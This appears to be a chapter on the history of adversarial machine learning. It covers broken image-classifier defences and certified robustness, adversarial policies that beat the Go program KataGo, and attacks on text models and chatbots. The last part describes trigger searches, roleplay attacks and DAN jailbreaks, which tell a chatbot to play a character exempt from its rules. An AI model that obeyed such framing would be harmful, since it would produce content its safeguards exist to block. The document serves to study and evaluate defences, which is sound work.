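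Some of the seven defences broke the gradient with steps, as in the rounding example. *Thermometer encoding* replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported that a network with this encoding labelled 50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attack, and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally to get its answer, but replaced the steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it through many small changes to the picture leads to an adversarial example. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at nearly 50%.

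Other defences relied on randomness. One resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size and border was unreliable for another. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random choices at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

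A third group of defences cleaned the picture with a long calculation, and the gradient became too large or too small to use when computed back through it. *PixelDefend*, for example, replaces each picture with a similar but more typical one. Its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the defence that partly survived, cleans pictures in a similar way, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

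Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defence is only hiding its gradient:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Larger permitted changes do not raise the success rate, or unlimited changes do not bring it to 100%.

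If a gradient attack is working properly, an attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as an outsider, since they can do anything the outsider can. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since they can replace it with a different one. In the original paper on thermometer encoding, pictures made on another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access cut it only to 80%, a sign that the full-access attack was not working properly.

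Biggio and colleagues had met a similar problem in 2013, when flat scores in neural networks stalled their attack on malware detectors until they added a second term to the attack's objective. The designers of the 2018 defences had in effect built the same obstacle into their classifiers and counted it as robustness.

### Training against a stronger attack

The two ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The more successful came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by writing down what a robust classifier should achieve:

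min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example any change that alters no pixel's brightness by more than 8 steps out of 255. The inner maximum is the attacker's task of finding the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest. The outer part is the developer's task of choosing parameters that keep this worst loss small on average over all pictures (E). If the worst loss for a picture is close to zero, no permitted change to it can fool the network.

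Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent*. Like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, this method follows the slope in small steps without leaving the permitted range. It starts from a random point in that range. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps for every training picture, so each round of training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

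Seven steps of the attack might still miss the change that raises the loss most. To check, the researchers restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual pictures. It ended at many different altered pictures, but the loss was nearly the same for all of them. They took this as evidence that no attack using gradients would do much better, but conceded that their search could have missed a few points with much higher loss.

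The resulting CIFAR-10 network labelled 45.8% of pictures correctly under the paper's strongest attack. On unaltered pictures it scored 87.3%, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. The more robust network therefore made more than twice as many errors on unaltered pictures. The loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures was much smaller on MNIST, where the network scored 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under attack.

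The experiments also showed that the method needs a strong attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack and allowed large changes, the network learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the stronger one. When they trained a small network against the stronger attack, it gave every picture the same label. A robust network has to draw a more complicated boundary between categories than a small network can represent.

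Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks, which were defended by training alone. Athalye and colleagues knew how the defence worked but could not disprove the paper's claims, which covered only changes of a stated kind and size. Under their attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%. They also noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others.

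### A guarantee within a radius

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a better one, so some researchers looked for *certified* defences, which come with a proof that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the label. Until 2019 most such proofs worked only for small networks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a much stronger guarantee for a method that works with networks of any size.

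In randomised smoothing, the program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and asks an ordinary classifier to label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. If a large majority of the copies get the same label, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the majority. The guaranteed radius is

R = (s/2) · (z(pA) − z(pB))

where s is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution: z(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

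R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these figures. An attacker who changes the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues showed that the top label loses votes fastest if the boundary between the two labels is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. In the example, the cloud's centre starts 1.28 standard deviations inside that boundary. With a noise strength of 0.5, that distance is 0.64, so a shift of 0.64 brings the centre to the boundary and ties the vote. Any smaller shift leaves the top label ahead. The formula is the best possible using pA and pB alone, because for any larger shift, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its answer.

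The radius limits the size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change a single value by 163 of its 255 steps. But a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can move each by less than half a step. The guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes across a whole picture than the eight steps per pixel that Mądry and colleagues had trained against on smaller pictures.

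For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported how many test pictures their classifier labelled correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius:

| Radius | Correct with guarantee | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise makes a larger radius possible but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The program also has to estimate pA by running the classifier many times, which slows each answer and leaves a small, adjustable chance that the guarantee is wrong. Smoothing therefore affects how the classifier is used as well as how it is trained.

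### Why designers tested their own defences weakly

The designers of the broken defences had usually tested them against some attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave a largely psychological explanation for why these tests were poor. After months of building a defence, a researcher is inclined to believe in it when the standard attacks fail. An attack that fails because the researcher ran it incorrectly also looks the same as a success for the defence. The researcher has to switch from building the defence to trying hard to break it just when the results look ready to publish.

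Defending a classifier is also harder than attacking it, because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a single successful attack disproves that. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that limiting the attacker's computing time makes no sense, since a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one.

Peer review did little to correct this. Reviewers at ICLR had accepted all seven of the defences with obfuscated gradients. Schwinn and colleagues blame a narrow focus on benchmark numbers, which encouraged researchers to keep producing improvised defences. The designers of the other ICLR defence that survived had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10, for changes half the usual size. Other papers at the conference claimed up to 80% for changes of the full size. Reviewers accepted the paper despite its low figure, but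 careful testing had made the defence look worse than others that turned out not to work.

Few people did the retesting, and Nicholas Carlini was an author of all four studies and later of the 2025 retest of language-model defences. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that his group became known for brief rebuttals. The work was laborious and mostly repetitive. Only four of the nine ICLR defences had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, and they spent five times as long rebuilding defences as attacking them. A defence that these few people did not examine might never have been seriously tested.

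### The rules, and thirteen more defences

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a set of rules for testing a defence, which they planned to keep up to date. The designer should first state a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, nobody can disprove the claim that the defence works. The designer should then attack the defence with methods adapted to it, and never rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, which Goodfellow and colleagues had not meant as a strong test. Attacks that need no gradient, attacks transferred from other models, and random noise help check whether the gradient is misleading. The designer should also report accuracy on ordinary pictures and release the code and the trained model.

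Under one of the rules, a paper that tests a defence with several attacks should count the defence's worst result on each picture. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half of the pictures, but on different halves. A paper that reports only one of these attacks will give the defence 50% accuracy, although an attacker who tries both will succeed on every picture.

The rules also apply to attackers. If a defence claims to resist changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it may be worth knowing about but does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues also warned against treating the list as a definitive test of whether a defence works, since a useless defence could satisfy every item, and the defence by Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy them all.

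In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues noted that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Most were no more robust than the undefended classifier or other baseline. The researchers contacted the designers beforehand, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

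Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques. The defences' designers had often tested them with an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had given the attack program the wrong goal, so even a perfect search for that goal might not have fooled the classifier. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. To get past defences that detect altered pictures, for example, the researchers sometimes took an ordinary picture from another category and altered the picture they wanted misclassified until both produced similar activity inside the network.

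Several of the thirteen defences added a new idea to adversarial training, and their designers claimed that the combination was stronger than either part. Many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had been two years earlier. Training a network against a weak attack does not teach it to resist stronger ones.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result is not a failure rate for all defences of the time. They also left open that some of the ideas might help with better implementation and testing. But the result shows that wide use of adaptive testing had not made published claims reliable. They also concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

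*A Geometric Framework* credits the stricter standards with greatly reducing the number of weak defences that attract attention, but the standards did not eliminate them. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a later defence from a top security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures and appeared to become more accurate under its designers' attack. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient one way helped the classifier, following it the other way should hurt. He changed one character of the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

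### Where the scores stand

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers uniformly with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular response to the 2019 rules. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so a defence's designers cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. One of the four attacks needs no gradient. But AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so a score is an upper limit on robustness. RobustBench therefore also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks.

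The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and allows each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 steps, as Mądry and colleagues did. RobustBench gives a 2019 model 59.53% accuracy under attack. The highest score in *Auto-ART* (2026) is 70.69%, from a 2023 model that the paper still calls state of the art. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 27% to 64% for the robust models it compares. On ImageNet, it lists a leading model with 62.12% accuracy under attack and 78.80% without an attack.

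Progress was faster at first. The CIFAR-10 record rose by about 14 points between Mądry's network and the 2019 model, and by 11 points in the four years after that. The 14-point gain is less certain because it compares results from different attacks. Carlini called the years after 2020 a plateau. The best listed network still misclassifies about three in ten small photographs when an attacker makes changes a person would hardly notice.

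Robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, the robust CIFAR-10 models score between 82% and 94% on these pictures, while an ordinary network scores 99.44%. The gap remains when the robust and ordinary networks have the same design.

### Without a distance or a correct label

The formula of Mądry and colleagues needs a set S of permitted changes and a correct label y from outside the network, and a chatbot's developer has neither. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that image researchers had to limit the attacker so that the correct label stayed the same, and small changes were a convenient way to do this. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, for example, is not an attack, because the correct label changes too. A chatbot's developer wants no harmful answers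 whatever the prompt says, so there is no original prompt that an attack has to stay close to. Without an agreed distance between prompts, a guaranteed radius like that of Cohen and colleagues cannot be defined.

The missing label makes defences harder to score. Rando and colleagues point out that when a language model judges the answers, a defence could use the same judge as a filter and block every answer it flags as harmful. The defence would get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

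Some checks used on image defences do not work for chatbots. An attack that may change an image in any way should always fool the classifier, so if it fails, the researcher knows the attack is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that automatic attacks on chatbots often fail even with complete freedom over the prompt, so a researcher cannot tell from such a failure whether the defence or the attack is at fault.

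After Carlini's talk, the researcher Adam Gleave suggested to him that text should be easier to defend than images. A picture can vary in about a million continuous values, while a prompt might have a thousand words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini agreed that this might make the problem a lot easier, but he worried about how to measure whether a defence worked. He said he could find out within two days for an image classifier, but he did not think anyone in the world knew how to do that for a language model.

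## A superhuman Go program that kept losing to the same kind of trick

Gleave, who suggested to Carlini that text should be easier to defend than images, has also worked on the board game Go, which looked easier still to defend. An attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and nobody disputes who won. The best Go programs also play far better than people, while image classifiers are at best slightly better than people at recognising pictures. If learned systems had these weaknesses only because they lacked skill, a superhuman Go program should not have them.

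Gleave and other researchers had earlier attacked programs that controlled simulated humanoid fighters. They used an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent play badly. The humanoids were less capable than people, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. The researchers turned to Go to test that explanation.

### How KataGo learns

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

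KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download and run. Its creator, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, designed it to learn with about a fiftieth of the computing that comparable programs needed. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A search program then uses the network to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and on KataGo's turns it explores the move c with the highest value of

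V(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the network's average estimate for the positions already examined after that move, and p(c) is the probability the network gave the move. N counts the positions examined from this point on, and n(c) counts those that follow c. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far. The second is larger for moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has hardly examined. α sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the replies that are worst for KataGo. Each position the search adds counts as one *visit*, so the number of visits per move measures how deeply KataGo searches.

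KataGo learned by playing against itself, a method called *self-play*. Training adjusted its network to predict the moves its search preferred and the results of the games. The version that researchers attacked in 2022 had trained on about 57 million games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that with 512 visits per move it would be rated over 600 points above the best human player, a gap at which the stronger side should win about 97% of games. The rating estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from games between programs.

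It was reasonable to expect self-play to produce a robust program because, like adversarial training, it constantly sets the program against an opponent trying to beat it. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play end in a strategy no opponent can exploit.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program much as Wu had trained KataGo, but had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it took a reply from KataGo's own network instead of assuming the strongest reply. The attackers therefore needed to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not use its parameters or gradients.

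An attacking program that loses every game to KataGo learns little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions. When it won more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it could beat the strongest version, they gradually increased how deeply KataGo searched.

The first weakness the attacking program found was close to a technicality. Under the rules used in KataGo's training, a game ends when both players pass, and stones still on the board count even if their owner could not have saved them. The attacking program left some hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed without capturing them, the attacking program passed too, and KataGo lost on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacking program took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

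The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that stopped it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacking program lost the next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions any move loses stones and a player should pass. Another attacking program learned to steer games into such positions.

Wang and colleagues next trained an attacking program from scratch against the patched KataGo. It won all 1,048 test games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against KataGo without the patch, it won 97.3% at the same number of visits. More search lowered its win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

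The attacking program needed just over a million practice games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. Many of its practice games were against a KataGo that searched deeply, so its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

### The ring of stones

The attacking program places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacking program captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the ring.

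The attacking program won against KataGo, which beats professionals, but was otherwise bad at Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points in the two games that the team published in *Human games*.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the program's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help during play. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

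For comparison, South Korea's top player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a handicap when he played KataGo in July 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game badly, won the second by protecting his lead, and then won the third. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported the series win as a first for a human.

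Wang and colleagues distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. KataGo's average was far above any person's, but its worst case was below that of an ordinary club player. Some people instead concluded from the amateur wins that KataGo was not superhuman, as the title of the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggests.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Pelrine beat one of them, Leela Zero, and other players used the trick against several more. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced player explained that the attacking program had memorised particular sequences for setting up the ring. Pelrine had understood the idea behind them and could adapt it. The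 attacking program's low win rates therefore greatly understated how vulnerable the other programs were.

### Training on positions from the attack

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an opponent was already carrying out the trick. By May 2023 the original attacking program lost all 50 of its test games against the new version, which used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their program further against the improved KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

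*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested later versions of KataGo. A retrained attacking program won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which had received a year of this training.

Another program, trained from an early copy of the attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into giving away two stones at a point where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, enough search for superhuman play, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

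In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an attacking program once more, and it won 75% of games against the May version with a larger, oblong ring. Including all its earlier training, this program had used 9% as much computing as KataGo.

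### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

The second defence automated this contest. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current attacking program, then trained the attacking program against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacking program and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each new attacker when it used 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

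The ninth attacking program trained against the final KataGo and won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also trained two attackers without access to the versions of KataGo from the earlier rounds. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The defence had therefore made successful attacks harder to find but had not eliminated them. It also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the version the researchers had started with.

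Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new weaknesses in KataGo took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to defend against them.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the blind spot came from its *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule might fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a *transformer*, the network design used in language models, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

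With deep search, the new program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of its three games against professionals. The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using rings. So convolution was not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

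The table gives the results for attacking programs that used rings and had trained against the version of the Go program they faced:

| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
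| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

A person would see the ring attacks as the same trick. They differ in where the ring is and in the shape of the group inside it, and an amateur who knows to capture the inner group can defeat nearly all of them. The retrained networks learned to handle the variants they had trained against but did not reliably handle new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays a copy of itself faces an opponent that judges rings just as badly, so it may never reach the positions that would correct the mistake.

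### Newer networks

*ResTNet* (2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original attacking program succeeded against it much less often than against a convolutional network, where its average success rate was 70.44%. KataGo's first round of defensive training had also stopped this original attack, but retrained attacks still worked.

In a note from April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* still described Go networks in general as weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture. KataGo adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported much stronger play with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. No one appears to have published an attempt to train a ring attacker against the transformer networks.

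### How far Go resembles a chatbot

Go should favour the defender. The attacker has at most a few hundred legal moves each turn, and the result of the game shows whether an attack worked. Better defence against tricks should also make a Go program play better, whereas a chatbot that refuses more requests can become less useful. If training could not remove one well-understood weakness under these conditions, there is little reason to expect greater skill and similar training to be enough to protect language models from jailbreaks.

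The experiments also favored the attacker. It could play as many games as its computing budget allowed against a frozen opponent, and it could learn from a clear win or loss in each one. A company that runs its own chatbot can close suspicious accounts or update the model while someone is looking for a jailbreak, but it can't do either for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Once the trick was known, attackers needed less practice, as Pelrine's wins showed.

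Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and neither study shows that a robust one is impossible. Since known attacks were easy to defend against, Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might work if researchers can find faster ways to produce varied ones. They also suggest training a program against many different opponents instead of copies of itself, and updating it while attackers are still learning how to beat it.

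## From misread text to jailbroken chatbots, 2016 to 2023

While some researchers tested image classifiers, others looked for the same weakness in programs that read text. They could not copy the image attacks directly, because a pixel can be changed imperceptibly, but changing one word can change what a sentence means, in which case the program should change its answer. One way around this was to leave the original text alone and add more text to it.

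### Sentences that distract a reading program

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) attacked programs that answer questions about a paragraph. Researchers had trained these programs on SQuAD, a 2016 collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, where every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit when a program's phrase overlaps with the correct one. The best program scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%, so the programs seemed to read almost as well as people.

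The attack added one sentence to the end of the paragraph. To write it, a program changed some details of the question, made up an answer to the changed question, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. One paragraph mentioned that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence gave another man's jersey number in an invented "Champ Bowl". The reading program had correctly named Elway when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it named the other man after the sentence was added.

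Across sixteen published programs, the average score fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In a second version of the attack, a search program picked ten words without regard for grammar, and the average for four reading programs fell to 6.7%. People's scores also fell on the grammatical version, from 92.6% to 79.5%, mostly because the attack kept the worst result from up to five altered paragraphs, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. People scored 89.2% when tested with a single added sentence chosen at random.

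Jia and Liang pointed out that these reading programs made the opposite mistake to image classifiers, which react to changes that don't affect what a picture shows. The programs failed to react to changes in meaning, and treated a sentence as an answer because it shared words with the question.

They also tried adversarial training. Retraining one program on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under the attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. They then put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different made-up answers. The retrained program scored 39.2%, hardly better than the original program's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and reject certain names. KataGo's developers had much the same problem with ring attacks six years later.

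### Triggers that work on any text

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same mistake whatever text followed it. With t for the trigger, x for an ordinary input and y for the output the attacker wants, they searched for the t that would

minimise E[ loss(y, f(t + x)) ]

where f is the model and E is the average over many inputs. Because tokens can't change gradually, the search needs a way to use the gradient for swaps. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, e. Replacing it with another token, e′, changes the loss by approximately

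(e′ − e) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. This estimate is often wrong, since two tokens can be far apart and the slope holds only nearby, but it gives the program a short list of promising swaps to test. The automated attacks on chatbots that appeared in 2023 use a similar search.

Wallace and colleagues first tried to cause wrong labels. Adding three words cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tested three programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does, adding the single word "nobody" made all three programs wrong more than 99% of the time. In the training data, that word was the strongest sign that two sentences contradict each other. The programs had learned a useful but fragile pattern, like those Ilyas and colleagues described for photographs in the same year.

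Their last target was GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that continues any text it receives. A continuation has no correct label, so the researchers wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that made similar text likely. With a trigger of six tokens, 63 of 100 continuations by the smallest GPT-2 contained an explicitly racist statement. The trigger included a word for a racial group, but that word alone produced such statements only 2% of the time. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a GPT-2 three times as large, which the researchers had not used in their search.

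The attacker's goal had changed from causing a wrong label to getting the model to produce text that most people would not want a program to write. The attack was not yet a jailbreak, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-2 to refuse anything.

### The laboratories attack their own chatbots

By 2022, AI companies were training chatbots to avoid harmful answers, and they began *red-teaming* them, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at DeepMind, automated this. One language model wrote test questions for a chatbot, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. The chatbot sometimes gave very offensive replies to harmless questions, and some ways of asking about groups of people drew far more offensive replies than others. This method can produce any number of test questions,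 but it finds only the kinds of harm that the classifier recognises.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns, in which the worker tried to make the chatbot behave badly. After every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is.

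The workers did not know which of four kinds of chatbot they were attacking:

- a plain language model, shown one example of a conversation so that it would reply like a chatbot
- the same model, shown fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a model that wrote sixteen replies, of which the scoring model kept the two least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that the scoring model rates highly

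Each type of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Showing a model fourteen examples gave no clear protection, although earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested it would. Choosing among sixteen replies protected best, but largely because the chosen replies were evasive. Only the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as their size increased.

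That last result looked encouraging for training as a remedy, but it came from the scoring model, and Anthropic had trained these chatbots to get high marks from that same model. The workers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. People also didn't agree well about what counted as success. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Even the safer models gave some very harmful replies.

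The collection of 38,961 attacks also lacked a method that Ganguli and colleagues found when they attacked the models informally themselves. When they asked the reinforcement-learning model to play a malevolent character, it complied because it had been trained to be helpful. They called such requests *roleplay attacks*. Three months later, members of the public discovered that the same method worked on ChatGPT.

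### What ChatGPT's users did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon posting screenshots of it answering questions it was supposed to refuse. Earlier attacks on learned systems had required programming skill and often access to the model, but anyone who could read and write could try to jailbreak ChatGPT and see whether it had worked.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the most active participants that December and January for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. Most worked in software or research, but others included an artist, a game designer and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for this work. Six called it prompt engineering, four red-teaming and two jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming" because the attackers meant no harm, although OpenAI had not asked for the attackers' help.

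Most of the interviewees attacked the models in their own time, out of curiosity or for amusement. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Some were also worried about the technology and wanted to show the public that the companies' safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. An attack usually took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon. The researchers had looked for people who published their jailbreaks, so the interviews are weak evidence about anyone who used jailbreaks quietly to do harm.

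One hobbyist described about a dozen people on Twitter who adopted and varied each other's ideas, as improvising actors do. Professionals learned from them too. A member of one company's red team said the team had begun with methods from academic research, but for its next systems it started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

Jailbreaking a chatbot required little expertise. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study of 92 people from different backgrounds, found that participants with no training in computing could do it, though those who considered themselves knowledgeable about jailbreaks tended to do better.

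In August 2023, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 people took turns attacking chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies had agreed to take part, and the White House supported the event.

### Counting the prompts

The best-known jailbreak of the period was DAN, short for "do anything now". Users told ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules, and repeated this point many times in the prompt. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and websites and in public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt they found dates from 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release, and variants were appearing on other forums a month later.

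The jailbreaks came from 803 user accounts. Most of these, 632, posted only one, but 28 kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 in eight months. Members of one Discord group asked each other not to post prompts publicly, and the group's family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

To see how many distinct ideas there were, Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording. They found 131 groups of prompts, which they call communities, and most had fewer than nine prompts. Later, longer prompts often combined several tricks. For example, a prompt might claim that the user had special privileges and also require the model to make up an answer if it did not know one.

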